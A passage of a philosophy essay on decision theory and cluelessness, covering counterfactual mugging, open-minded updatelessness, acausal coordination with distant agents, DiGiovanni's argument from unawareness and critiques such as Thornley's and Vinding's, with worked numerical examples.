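and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses her $100. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, followers of CDT and EDT refuse at this point, while updateless decision theory tells her to pay.

A commenter on Nesov's post offers an everyday version. A company has two lottery tickets left at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. Your neighbour buys one for you while you are out, and it loses. Many people would feel they owed him $100. This is weaker support for paying Omega than it seems, because staying on good terms with a neighbour is a separate reason to pay him.

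If the agent had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing to pay. Nesov rules this out by having her hear of the game only after the coin has landed. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the expected value calculation comes from. She learns that there was a coin and that it landed tails at almost the same moment, so there may never have been a time when she thought heads was 50% likely. To calculate an expected value of $4,950, she has to use the beliefs she would have had if someone had described the game to her earlier.

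### Which earlier standpoint?

Another commenter adds a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is the better policy if p is above about 33%.

Now suppose that Omega turns up and the coin lands tails. The agent's verdict depends on the standpoint from which she judges.

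| Standpoint | Value of paying, compared with refusing |
|---|---|
| After the coin lands | −$100 |
| After Omega appears, but before the toss | +$4,950 |
| Before anyone appears, if she has thought only of Omega | +$4,950 |
| Before anyone appears, if she thinks Omega and No-mega equally likely | −$2,525 |

Some commenters said that No-mega stops mattering once Omega has appeared. One replied that an updateless agent isn't supposed to use that fact, because she learned it, just as she learned the result of the toss. This seems right if she takes the earliest standpoint, but updatelessness alone doesn't determine how far back she should go.

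In the same discussion, Yudkowsky also said that he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega. He would therefore get No-mega's money only if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about No-mega, rather than what he would do in ignorance. A complete policy has to specify what the agent does in each state of awareness, and a predictor may consider only one of them.

### Revising the earlier standpoint

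Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose a rule for agents whose awareness grows. They worry that advanced AI systems might try to win a commitment race by binding themselves before they have thought of everything that matters. Under this rule, an agent who conceives of a new possibility replaces her starting beliefs with the ones she should have had if she had been aware of it all along. She then follows the policy that those revised beliefs recommend, as far as her past actions allow. When she only learns which of the known possibilities is true, she leaves her starting beliefs unchanged.

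In the mugging, hearing of Omega's game for the first time is awareness growth, so the agent adds the game to her starting beliefs and gives heads a probability of 50%. Learning that the coin landed tails doesn't change those starting beliefs, and she pays. If No-mega then occurs to her, she revises them again. If she decides she should have given No-mega a probability of 10%, she still pays, because paying has an expected value of $4,455 and refusing has one of $1,000. She refuses if she settles on 50%.

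Their own example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver predicts Alice's policy perfectly and moves first. If her policy is to dare no matter what he does, a normal driver swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. A crash gives her −10. Alice therefore commits to daring. It hasn't occurred to her that some drivers dare no matter what she does, perhaps because they have made their own commitment or like crashing. She first thinks of this possibility when she sees the other driver dare.

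A "closed-minded" Alice ignores the new idea and crashes. Closed-mindedness isn't always well defined, because an agent may discover a rule that forbids what her plan tells her to do. An open-minded Alice asks what probability q she should have given to such drivers at the start. Always daring then has an expected value of −10q and swerving has a value of −1, so she swerves if q is above 10%. If she settles on 5%, she keeps daring, even though she can see such a driver coming.

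### Learning something and thinking of something

The proposal has to distinguish thinking of a possibility from learning that it is true. The coin is a clear case of learning. But seeing the other driver dare gives Alice both the idea of a driver who always dares and strong evidence that she has met one. She has to keep the idea and set the evidence aside, so she has to guess how plausible she would have found the hypothesis without the evidence, even though only the evidence made her think of it.

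Very little constrains that guess. If she treats all the types she can name as equally likely, q is 50%, but a story about how such drivers might have evolved could easily give 5%, and the two values lead to opposite actions. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of rule open. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew finds that arguments which all support the same rule for responding to new evidence support several different rules for responding to new possibilities.

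De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that ordinary Bayesianism can handle awareness growth, because a new possibility always refines an existing one, even if that is only a catch-all. If that is right, and if dividing a hypothesis doesn't change its total probability, Alice has less freedom. Suppose she originally gave "something I haven't thought of" a probability of 5%. Then q can't be more than 5%, and she should keep daring. The open-minded rule, by contrast, lets her decide that 5% was too low.

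Thinking of a possibility is even harder to separate from learning whether it is true in mathematics, where someone might think of a theorem and see its proof at the same moment. To stay updateless, she would need the probability she should have given the theorem without the proof, and nobody knows how to set such probabilities. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, its defenders accept this but reply, fairly, that the same problem affects every theory that relies on probabilities for mathematical claims.

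### Choosing what someone else will think of

If a normal driver knows that Alice is open-minded and that her q would be above 10%, he can dare on purpose so that she thinks of drivers who always dare and therefore swerves. Macé and colleagues call this exploitation. They also describe a variant in which the agent refuses to revise her policy whenever revising would make her exploitable. Under that variant, Alice must keep daring. If 20% of drivers really do always dare, she averages −2, while the exploitable Alice gets −1, so Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version.

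Kokotajlo objected that commitment races would continue, because an agent could adopt a "crazy" strategy so that others would become aware of it, revise their starting beliefs and give in. The reply was that an agent who had been aware of such strategies from the beginning would also have given in, so open-mindedness leaves her no worse off than full awareness would. Others can gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know about.

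This kind of pressure could lead the altruist to give up her policy of refusing threats. In the running example, the policy made cooperating worthwhile again, but she did worse with it than without it if many agents had committed themselves without considering her policy. An altruist who adopts the policy and only later thinks of such inflexible agents will therefore abandon it, and an agent that foresees this has a reason to become inflexible.

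The reply to Kokotajlo also assumes that her awareness ends up complete, or at least balanced, but someone could influence her by choosing which possibilities to mention. One commenter on Nesov's post imagined a third predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who *would* pay Omega. If she thinks all three predictors are equally likely, she pays, because paying is worth about $4,983 and refusing about $3,333. If she has heard of only Omega and No-mega, she refuses. Someone who wanted that outcome could tell her about No-mega but not the third predictor, without saying anything false.

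### Possibilities that never go away

An updateless agent can also give too much weight to a possibility that she now knows to be false. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024; UDT is updateless decision theory) describes an agent who at first gives a 50% probability to ending up in Lizard World, where the lizards reward anyone who would refuse Omega on Earth. If the reward is large enough, she refuses Omega even after she learns that she is on Earth and will never receive it, because she still follows the policy that looked best under her initial probabilities.

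Wei Dai doubted that this problem was specific to updateless decision theory, since any agent with strange enough starting beliefs might avoid apples all her life in the hope of a reward after death. Dai added that sensible starting beliefs would give such ideas little weight. Another commenter suggested that worlds that reward an act might balance worlds that penalise it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the case, but still expects that possibilities the agent knows to be false will often influence her more than what she knows about the world she is in. This puts her at a disadvantage compared with an agent who updates, since that agent can at least rule out Lizard World by looking around.

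Demski considers a principle on which agents update on every fact after a delay. He uses it mainly to show how an updateless agent can refuse to learn, and doesn't claim that rational agents must follow it. Suppose Omega asks an agent for $100 every week, always citing the same coin toss, and would have paid her $10,000 a week had it landed heads. A strictly updateless agent pays forever. An agent who updates after a delay pays at first and stops once the toss is old enough.

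Demski also sketches a bargain between the two ways the coin could have landed. Omega will come five times and she has $500. If she maximises the product of her final wealth on heads and on tails, as in the Nash bargaining solution, she pays twice, which leaves her with $20,500 on heads or $300 on tails.

An obvious objection is that an agent who knows she will stop paying has a reason to rewrite herself so that she can't stop. Demski answers that nobody has proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. A commenter thinks they would often change themselves, because an agent's earlier and later decisions may be correlated with those of different agents. For example, a person's decision about how to program an AI system is probably correlated mainly with the decisions of other evolved beings, whereas the system's own decision a thousand years later may be correlated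 mainly with those of other AI systems.

### Binding oneself early or learning first

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no rule of this kind removes the trade-off. An agent who lets her action depend on a piece of information can respond better to the world, but others can exploit that dependence. Ignoring the information prevents this exploitation, but she may then act on beliefs that are badly wrong.

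If an agent learns everything and then decides which information to use, others can exploit that decision if it depends on what she has learned. If it doesn't, she has fixed it in advance. Soto notes that she could escape this dilemma if she knew exactly which situations lay ahead, because she could then commit to using a fact in one situation and ignoring it in another. Usually she doesn't know, and she may not have conceived of most of the situations.

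Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent still learns freely and responds to each fact as her past self would have wanted, so information can't harm her. Soto agreed with this description but said that the past self has to decide which responses to allow. Past selves with different beliefs will decide differently, and two of them may clash.

Another commenter proposed that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe, so that thinking harder never puts them at a disadvantage. Soto doubted that anyone can cleanly separate calculation from observation. Soto also doubted that all other agents would give up the advantage of committing before doing the calculations.

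He sees open-minded updatelessness as a way of exploring which partial commitments look safe to us now. A defender answered that if an agent knows of a specific way staying open-minded could harm her, the rule itself can require her to stop, and if she knows of none, it would be arbitrary to assume one. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't protect her from harms she hasn't thought of.

### An evidentialist in the same cases

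An ordinary evidentialist updates on everything, so she doesn't need to reconstruct an earlier standpoint. When Omega asks for $100, she refuses. The possibilities of Lizard World and No-mega don't affect her decision, and if she meets No-mega instead, she gets $10,000.

Before the toss, though, her refusal leaves her $4,950 worse off in expectation than an agent who would pay. In the discussion of Soto's post, Kollin pointed out that she needn't be inconsistent, because she can foresee that she won't pay and so never plan to pay. Wei Dai replied that before the toss she would still turn herself into someone who pays, if she could. But she can do this only if she has thought of Omega's game by then, and in Nesov's story she hasn't.

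She might pay after all if Omega predicts her choice by simulating her. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the simulation Omega runs when the coin lands heads, and she cares only about the original's money. Then paying is equally likely to earn the original $10,000 or cost her $100, so its expected value is again $4,950.

In the game of Chicken, the evidentialist always swerves when she sees the other driver dare, so normal drivers always dare against her.

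| Alice's approach | 5% of drivers always dare | 20% of drivers always dare |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to her original policy | −0.5 | −2 |
| Open-minded, with the right q | −0.5 | −1 |
| Updates on everything | −1 | −1 |

The open-minded approach does at least as well as the others in both columns, but only if Alice estimates q correctly. If she estimates 5% when the true figure is 20%, she keeps daring and averages −2, while the evidentialist gets −1 without estimating q.

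The two approaches mostly agree on whether the altruist should cooperate. When she first thinks of threats, she revises the sum from +249 to −51 and stops cooperating, whether she is an open-minded agent or an evidentialist. If she had committed to cooperating while the sum was still +249, she would have to keep cooperating.

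## Whether the overall sign can be known

Weak correlation and threats can each turn the running example's +249 negative, and the altruist has to allow for both at once. Suppose she thinks that d, the increase in each stranger's probability of cooperating, could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1. The low end fits the view, which DiGiovanni and Buhler share, that agents are correlated mainly with those who have the same values. Suppose she also thinks that acausal reasoning could make each of 1,000 agents more likely to threaten her by some amount t between 0 and 0.05. If the other invented numbers stay as they were, cooperating is worth

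3,000d − 51 − 6,000t

| | No extra threats (t = 0) | Many extra threats (t = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation (d = 0.1) | +249 | −51 |
| Weak correlation (d = 0.001) | −48 | −348 |

The value of cooperating therefore ranges from −348 to +249, and cooperating is worthwhile only if d is greater than 0.017 + 2t. If she learns that d is 0.001 or that t is 0.05, she can conclude that cooperating does harm, whatever the other number is. Learning the best case for only one of them doesn't settle the sign. If she learns that there are no extra threats, the range is still −48 to +249, and if she learns that d is 0.1, it is −51 to +249.

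She would need evidence about both d and t to narrow the range to positive values. If she could show that d is at least 0.04 and t at most 0.01, cooperating would be worth at least +9. To estimate d, she would want to know whether people with different values respond alike to the case for cooperating. To estimate t, she would want to know whether agents who can model her tend to adopt norms against extortion, and whether a policy of refusing threats deters them. Cooperating only when strangers gain a great deal helps with weak correlation but not with threats. If b is 100 instead of 3, the bottom-left result in the table rises from −48 to +49, but the bottom-right result is still −251.

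She could also average over the range, but the result depends on how she weights the values. If she treats all values of d and t in their ranges as equally likely, cooperating is worth −49.5. If she thinks small values of t are much more likely, so that t averages 0.005, cooperating is worth +70.5. Both weightings are consistent with her ranges.

None of this includes a catch-all for possibilities she hasn't thought of. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the answer depends on one of them, in which case cooperating could be worth anything from −2,000 to +2,000. The full range is then about −678 to +599, and even knowing d and t exactly wouldn't always determine the sign.

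### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni thinks that everyone who tries to compare acts by their total consequences has a problem like this. A summary that DiGiovanni published in June 2026 sets out the argument in three premises:

1. The normative premise is about what justifies a preference. To be justified in preferring act A to act B on impartial altruistic grounds, a person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself would give A a higher expected value. This idealised self has the same evidence but can add up all the possible consequences. It isn't enough that A seems good by some rule of thumb.
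2. The conceptual premise is about coarse understanding. If a person understands the consequences of A and B too coarsely, she has no grounds for expecting her idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it. She shouldn't give the acts precise expected values, and she shouldn't always force herself to compare them by making a best guess.
3. The empirical premise is that, largely because of unawareness, our understanding of any two acts' consequences across the cosmos really is that coarse.

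DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. A person may still have other reasons to prefer one act to another, such as honesty or compassion.

The first premise doesn't require the person to know what her idealised self would conclude. If she has exactly as much reason to think the answer would be +x as −x, for every x, she should expect it to be zero. There can be impartial reasons for each act, but DiGiovanni claims that the *balance* of those reasons doesn't favour either one. This claim rests on more than the possibility of unknown consequences. As DiGiovanni explained in September 2026, we have evidence about them that points in both directions, and no good way to weigh it.

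Much therefore depends on how much coarseness is acceptable. Under DiGiovanni's test, there is too much if the comparison changes when someone fills in the missing details in different but equally arbitrary ways. The altruist's averages of −49.5 and +70.5 illustrate a failure of this test, but the ranges behind them are invented, so they don't show that real acausal coordination fails it.

### Where acausal effects come in

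The series of essays behind the summary includes a story about someone who wants to stop AI systems from permanently disempowering humans. The narrator first wonders whether a future that humans control would be better, and whether the work might have harmful side effects. Then it occurs to the narrator that this reasoning has covered only the part of the universe that people can physically affect. Acausal effects might matter far more, and the narrator has four worries about them:

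- The choice could affect what correlated agents do, and so help or harm whatever other agents value, in ways that are hard to add up.
- It could influence commitment races, whose results may depend on strange details of who commits to what and when.
- There may be "totally different forms of acausal trade we haven't thought of yet".
- The answer may depend on subtle questions in decision theory, or about how to reason as one of many similar observers, that the narrator is confused about.

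The first two are cases of coarse understanding, since the altruist already has terms for correlated agents and threats but can't estimate them well. The third involves possibilities missing from her list. The fourth is doubt about which decision theory is right. The wager of MacAskill and colleagues offers a way to handle doubt about EDT, but it requires an estimate of what cooperating is worth if EDT is right. Someone who prefers FDT must also decide which strangers count as running her procedure, and that decision alone could change the answer from +249 to −51.

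The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a related worry in his 2021 essay *Can you control the past?*, that we may be early in a series of conclusions in which later ones reverse earlier ones. The altruist's sum has already changed sign twice, but this is weak evidence for such a series because both reversals come from invented numbers.

Real reversals would be better evidence, and DiGiovanni relies partly on past discoveries that changed whether a project looked good or bad. A commenter asked for the clearest kind of example, in which estimates moved from a narrow range on one side of zero to a narrow range on the other. The commenter doubted that one of DiGiovanni's examples, early efforts to raise awareness of the risks of advanced AI, had ever looked clearly good. The challenge is reasonable, because if an estimate was always very uncertain, its crossing zero is little evidence of how often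 well-supported conclusions fail. Few people have ever had a well-supported estimate for acausal coordination, so its record can't show how often such estimates reverse, but it also gives the altruist no reason to trust her current total.

### Do unknown effects cancel out?

One reply is that effects nobody can foresee should make no difference to the expected value. MacAskill takes this view of how our acts change who is born over the coming millennia. Any act may do great harm this way, but it may equally do more good than we expected, so we can judge it by the effects we can estimate.

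DiGiovanni answers that this symmetry no longer holds after a discovery. Suppose the altruist assumes that everything she hasn't thought of favours cooperating and refusing equally, and then she discovers a new kind of threat. The discovery should change her view of what else she may have missed. There could be more dangers of the same sort, or she might have noticed the dangers first because she was worried about them. It would be surprising if these considerations balanced exactly.

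On its own, that isn't a good argument against cancellation. Someone about to toss a fair coin for $100 expects to gain nothing on average, even though she knows she will soon be $100 richer or poorer. In the same way, the altruist can set the value of unknown effects at zero today and still expect to revise it after her next discovery. DiGiovanni must also claim that the altruist already has evidence on both sides that she can't weigh. A commenter replied that if she has such evidence, she should use it to make a better estimate. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence suggests several different corrections and doesn't determine which one she should make.

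The further claim is plausible for acausal coordination. The altruist has specific reasons to expect both further benefits and further dangers, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, and she doesn't know that they balance in the way we know the two sides of a coin are alike. It is more reasonable to assume that unknown effects cancel out when they have nothing to do with how agents reason, such as whether her donation delays a stranger's bus.

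### Should credences be sharp?

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that a rational person's credences should be sharp, meaning that each is a single number. If he is right, the altruist's sum must have one expected value, and its sign can be indeterminate only if she has made a mistake.

He considers two bets on a claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Suppose someone's credence in the claim ranges from 10% to 80%. The first bet is worth between −$5 and +$12.50 to her, and the second between −$7.50 and +$10, so under DiGiovanni's unanimity rule she may turn down either. If the bets come one after the other, she may turn down both and miss the guaranteed $5.

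In a summary, DiGiovanni responds to a similar argument, in which a trader exploits someone who treats options as incomparable. DiGiovanni says these arguments assume separability, the principle that a person's choice at each stage should depend only on what is still available to her. If she rejects separability, she can treat the two bets as a single plan and take both. Rejecting it has a drawback, because the principle is a natural one, but DiGiovanni considers it far less plausible than the normative premise.

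Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends precise estimates on practical grounds. He accepts that unknown consequences are unlikely to cancel out and probably matter more than the ones we can assess. But he holds that people like us make better decisions when we settle on a number and maximise expected value, even if the number is fragile, meaning that new evidence could easily change it. DiGiovanni replies that this begs the question, because judging which method leads to better decisions requires us to have already decided how to average over the situations in which people might use it.

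The case for sharp credences applies to acausal coordination as much as to anything else, but it wouldn't help the altruist much. If she adopted sharp credences, her sum would have a sign for her. Another careful person with the same evidence could still choose different sharp credences and get the opposite sign, and neither would ever find out who was closer to the truth.

### Are our guesses better than chance?

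Lewis also argues that people's guesses about hard geopolitical questions are better than chance, and that similar thinking should make our guesses about which acts do more good better than nothing. Even slight accuracy would be enough to make the guesses worth following. If the altruist gains 300 by choosing correctly and loses 300 by choosing wrongly, following guesses that are right 51% of the time is worth +6 on average.

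DiGiovanni accepts that forecasting records are some evidence for this, but doubts that they outweigh the other considerations. Our intuitions about total consequences may reflect bias in the ideas that occur to us, and explicit models of those consequences also deserve some weight. If the altruist can say only that her accuracy is between 45% and 55%, following her guesses is worth between −30 and +30.

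Lewis's argument is much weaker for distant agents than for geopolitics. Geopolitical forecasters can find out whether they were right and improve, but nobody has ever scored a prediction about what a correlated agent did in another galaxy. A person with a good record on elections could still be systematically wrong about acausal threats.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, published in August 2026, compares DiGiovanni's conclusion to radical scepticism, such as doubt about whether the external world exists. If we had to give up every belief we couldn't prove to a sceptic, we would have almost none left. DiGiovanni says that we need only more justification for one comparison than for its opposite, not proof, and that everyday choices usually meet this standard because they don't depend on the fate of the whole cosmos.

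Comparisons with scepticism are somewhat persuasive when the conclusion casts doubt on a belief we already held confidently, such as that saving a child is better than letting her drown. They are much less persuasive here, because hardly anyone starts out confident that cooperating with distant strangers does good.

### Third options and coin tosses

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged DiGiovanni's argument in an August 2026 essay competition. In his main example, an altruist has no idea whether some claim X is true. Her admissible probabilities for X run from below 1% to above 99%. The table shows how many lives each option saves in expectation when the probability of X is 0.5% and when it is 99.5%.

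| Option | Probability of X is 0.5% | Probability of X is 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Save 100 people if X is true | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 people if X is false | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 person for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin to choose between the first two | 50 | 50 |

Suppose first that there is no coin. Neither gamble is better than the certain rescue of one person under every admissible probability, so by DiGiovanni's first premise the agent isn't justified in preferring either gamble to it. But whatever the probability of X, at least one of the gambles is much better than the certain rescue. Thornley thinks choosing the certain rescue would be wrong, and concludes that the first premise is false.

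He then adds the option of tossing the coin, which saves 50 people in expectation under every admissible probability, so DiGiovanni's own unanimity rule favours it over saving one person. More generally, if an act isn't best under any admissible probability function, some random mixture of the other acts is better than it under all of them. This result goes back to a 1984 paper and holds when there are finitely many basic acts and the set of probability functions is closed and has no gaps. If any of our real options is like the certain rescue, DiGiovanni's conclusion is false.

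Thornley thinks giving exactly $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is such an option, because reflection could hardly lead anyone to conclude that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't show that $5 is worse than one of them, since all three might be equally good. Another asked whether the same test would rule out every donation. Thornley replied that extreme acts, such as giving away everything, are more likely to pass because there is no larger gift to compare them with. He recommends choosing an act that is uniquely best under at least one admissible probability function.

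Jesse Clifton, from whom DiGiovanni drew several of the ideas in the series, replied to Thornley. Clifton objected that being best under one function is very weak support for an act, because the same act may be terrible under another. He also found it odd to prefer the coin toss, because once the coin has landed, the altruist must carry out one of the gambles and no longer has any reason to prefer it to the certain rescue.

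Thornley's example is a good reason to doubt that unawareness makes *every* pair of acts incomparable, but it doesn't show whether the altruist should cooperate. In the running example, cooperating is best if d is 0.1 and there are no threats, and refusing is best if d is 0.001, so Thornley's rule permits both. Tossing a coin between them only halves the possible gains and losses.

A mixture would help her if she had a third option that did well where cooperating does badly. She might find one for the threats she knows about, perhaps by supporting work on deterring extortion. It is hard to see how she could find one for effects she has never thought of, because she would have to know when they made cooperating harmful.

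### Degrees of justification

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) accepts imprecise credences but rejects the unanimity rule, known as maximality. Suppose an act's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing lifelong torture for a whole group. Under maximality, the act isn't comparable with doing nothing, because it is slightly worse on one admissible probability function. If trivial new evidence removes the nanosecond, the act becomes clearly better. Vinding finds it implausible that overwhelming support should make no difference until the last small objection is removed.

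He proposes that one act can be better than another to some degree. As a simple illustration, if an act's expected value ranges from a low point L below zero to a high point H above it, its degree of betterness compared with doing nothing is

(L + H) / (H − L)

The score is 1 if the whole range is above zero, −1 if it is all below, and close to 0 if the range is balanced around zero. An act with a certain benefit of 1 and unknown further effects between −100 and +100 has a range of −99 to +101 and a score of 0.01, so the unknown effects weaken the case for the act but don't eliminate it. For the altruist's range of −348 to +249, the score is −99/597, or about −0.17, which counts mildly against cooperating.

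DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the criticism of maximality but expects the same problem to return. The ends of the range are vague, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to think the top is further from zero than the bottom, or the reverse. The running example supports this reply. If the altruist sets the highest plausible value of t at 0.02 instead of 0.05, the range becomes −168 to +249 and the score becomes +0.19. The sign of the score therefore depends on where she sets that limit, and she has no good way to locate it.

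Vinding replies that vagueness would leave far fewer cases undecided than maximality does. He mainly defends general strategies such as research, and he thinks the arguments for them are stronger than those against. DiGiovanni thinks those strategies could also have large side effects that we understand too coarsely to weigh.

Another judge of the competition raised a technical objection to a more general version of Vinding's score, which compares the midpoints of two acts' ranges. Its verdict can change when we add a background that is the same whichever act we choose. In Vinding's example there are four admissible probability functions:

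| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The difference between A and B is the same under each function with or without the background, yet A scores better without it and B scores better with it. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, since the background affects what we expect the total outcome to be. But it seems a serious drawback for acausal coordination, because in a very large universe the altruist's choice doesn't affect nearly everything, even acausally. Under this score, her uncertainty about that background could decide whether she should cooperate. She could avoid this by scoring the difference between the two acts, which is how the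 −0.17 above was calculated, but the boundaries would still be vague.

Despite these problems, Vinding is right that a small chance of slight harm shouldn't cancel an overwhelming case for an act, and a good rule for imprecise credences should reflect that. But the altruist doesn't have an overwhelming case, because her possible losses are about as large as her possible gains.

### A simulation of clueless agents

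Another entry simulated agents with imprecision to test its practical effects. The person who submitted it disclosed that Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the whole essay and its code, and reported reproducing the results.

The first simulation has ten projects whose true values are random, so about half do harm, and a safe option worth zero. An agent makes 500 choices and gets noisy feedback about each project it tries. The study compares the total value that different agents achieve, averaged over 300 runs:

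| Agent | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Has precise credences and updates them | About 661 |
| Has imprecise credences and picks at random among options that nothing clearly beats | About 670 |
| Has imprecise credences and takes the safe option unless a project is clearly better | 0 |

The cautious agent learned nothing because it never tried anything. The agent that picked at random started with the same imprecise beliefs, but it did as well as the agent with precise beliefs because its choices produced the evidence it lacked.

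The second simulation removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two acts, with evidence that favours neither. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a precise best guess and tossing a coin each gained 0.001 on average, with a standard error of 0.002. This was bound to happen because the design made the guess unrelated to the truth.

In the third model, an agent can stay in a familiar area worth 1 per step or explore an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the new area is worth 2 per step. Otherwise the agent loses 50 once and returns. Exploring is worthwhile over 100 steps if p is above 34%, and over 500 steps if p is above 9%. An agent who can say only that p is between 15% and 90% should therefore explore if it has 500 steps, and DiGiovanni's unanimity rule gives the same answer.

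DiGiovanni made three objections. First, the argument from unawareness never favoured inaction as a default. Second, discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all the ones that could change an act's sign. Third, we don't know how many steps we have, so we can't tell whether the benefits of exploring will arrive in time to outweigh any harm it does.

The second simulation is the closest match for acausal coordination. Cooperating with distant agents produces no feedback about what they did, so the altruist can't copy the agent that learned by picking at random. She can explore to a limited extent by thinking and reading, which may reveal considerations such as threats. But no amount of thinking is likely to reveal everything that matters about the rest of the universe, as a single visit does for the new area in the third model.

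### The competition's outcome

In *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for responses to DiGiovanni's series, and up to $50,000 for an original solution or a critique decisive enough to move the debate. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists many of the essays, which forum users discussed from 17 to 23 August. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good.

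The three winning essays, out of 76 entries, were Thornley's, Vinding's and a defence of one form of bracketing, which means setting aside the effects we are clueless about. The judges withheld the large prize, which remains open. They saw some promise in the winning approaches but said their minds hadn't changed significantly.

They explained why in their comments. Clifton didn't think that Thornley's thin kind of support should override other moral views. One judge was unsure how to understand betterness that comes in degrees, and another thought the boundaries of our credences might be too vague even for verdicts that come in degrees. The essay on bracketing relied on whether an act is better or worse for particular people, which a judge noted can depend on how we identify people who don't exist yet.

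The result is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. The three judges were DiGiovanni, Clifton and Andreas Mogensen, whose *Maximal Cluelessness* had reached a similar conclusion years earlier. They were well placed to understand the essays, but they had spent years working on the view the entrants were attacking. Critics of that view might have judged the essays less strictly.

### Does doing good here do good elsewhere?

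A simpler response avoids estimating d or t. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* suggests that, naively, whatever is good here should also have good acausal effects in expectation, except that acausal reasoning may favour somewhat more cooperation and virtue ethics.

The running example offers some support for this. If the altruist uses her resource for her own values, she gains 1 directly, and 50 more of the agents who share her values do the same, for a total of 51. But this gives her a reason to carry on doing ordinary good, and no reason to make sacrifices for strangers, which is what the sum was meant to settle.

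In a discussion with DiGiovanni, a critic argued similarly that we can easily think of simulators that would be pleased or indifferent if things went well for us, but struggle to think of one that would want things to go badly. DiGiovanni replied that the effects we can think of are a tiny and biased sample of those that matter, and that subtle problems in applying acausal decision theories give us reason to expect more surprises. The critic still thought we could make reasonable guesses about what simulators want.

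DiGiovanni allows that this ignorance may be temporary. With enough information about the cosmos and good enough reasoning from it, someone could in principle compare acts without observing their total effects. DiGiovanni thinks very advanced AI systems might manage this, but might still fail if facts about simulators or causally disconnected worlds are impossible to obtain.

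## Acting, researching or waiting

An altruist who can't tell whether cooperating does more good than harm still has to decide what to do with her resource. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) starts from maximality, which permits an act unless some alternative beats it under every admissible probability function.

When the altruist didn't know how well strangers understood her values, this rule would have permitted her to choose either the small, certain good or the less demanding way of cooperating, which could lose 15.9 or gain 224.1.

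Many people would want more guidance than this, and would say she should do the good she can see and ignore what she can't assess. Kollin and colleagues try to turn that intuition into an exact rule, which they call bracketing.

### Two ways of bracketing

Their main example is Andreas Mogensen's choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, with invented values:

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child who wants a wish | Future generations |
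|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria | 10 | 0 | −100 if resources run out, otherwise 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 if resources run out, otherwise 50 |

Suppose the chance that resources run out is 30% after the Make-A-Wish donation but anywhere from 30% to 80% after the malaria donation, which might increase the population. The Make-A-Wish donation is then worth 6 and the malaria donation between −60 and +15, so maximality permits either. If the donor leaves future generations out of the calculation, the malaria donation is better, because it is worth 10 and the Make-A-Wish donation is worth 1.

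The rule has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, she compares the acts for each person separately, sets aside everyone for whom the comparison is indeterminate, and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, she looks for groups whose *total* welfare she can compare between the acts, but where adding anyone else would make the comparison indeterminate. She prefers an act if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. If an act is better for some groups and worse for others, she has no verdict. Both versions favour the malaria donation.

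### One person nearby and many far away

In the running example, suppose that one person lives near the altruist, one near each of the 100 like-minded agents, and one near each of the 1,000 strangers. Each person near the altruist or a like-minded agent loses 1 if that agent cooperates. Each person near a stranger gains 3 if that stranger cooperates and loses 6 if the altruist's acausal reasoning leads to a threat there. As before, d is between 0.001 and 0.1, and the extra probability of a threat is between 0 and 0.05.

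| People affected | Number | Expected effect of cooperating on each |
|---|---|---|
| Near the altruist | 1 | −1 |
| Near like-minded agents | 100 | −0.5 |
| Near strangers | 1,000 | Between −0.297 and +0.3 |

Under bottom-up bracketing, she sets aside the 1,000 people near strangers. The others would lose 51 in total if she cooperated, so she refuses. Under top-down bracketing, each of the largest groups contains the 101 people who lose and any 170 of the people near strangers. Those 170 could together gain at most 51. Refusing is better for every such group, so she refuses again.

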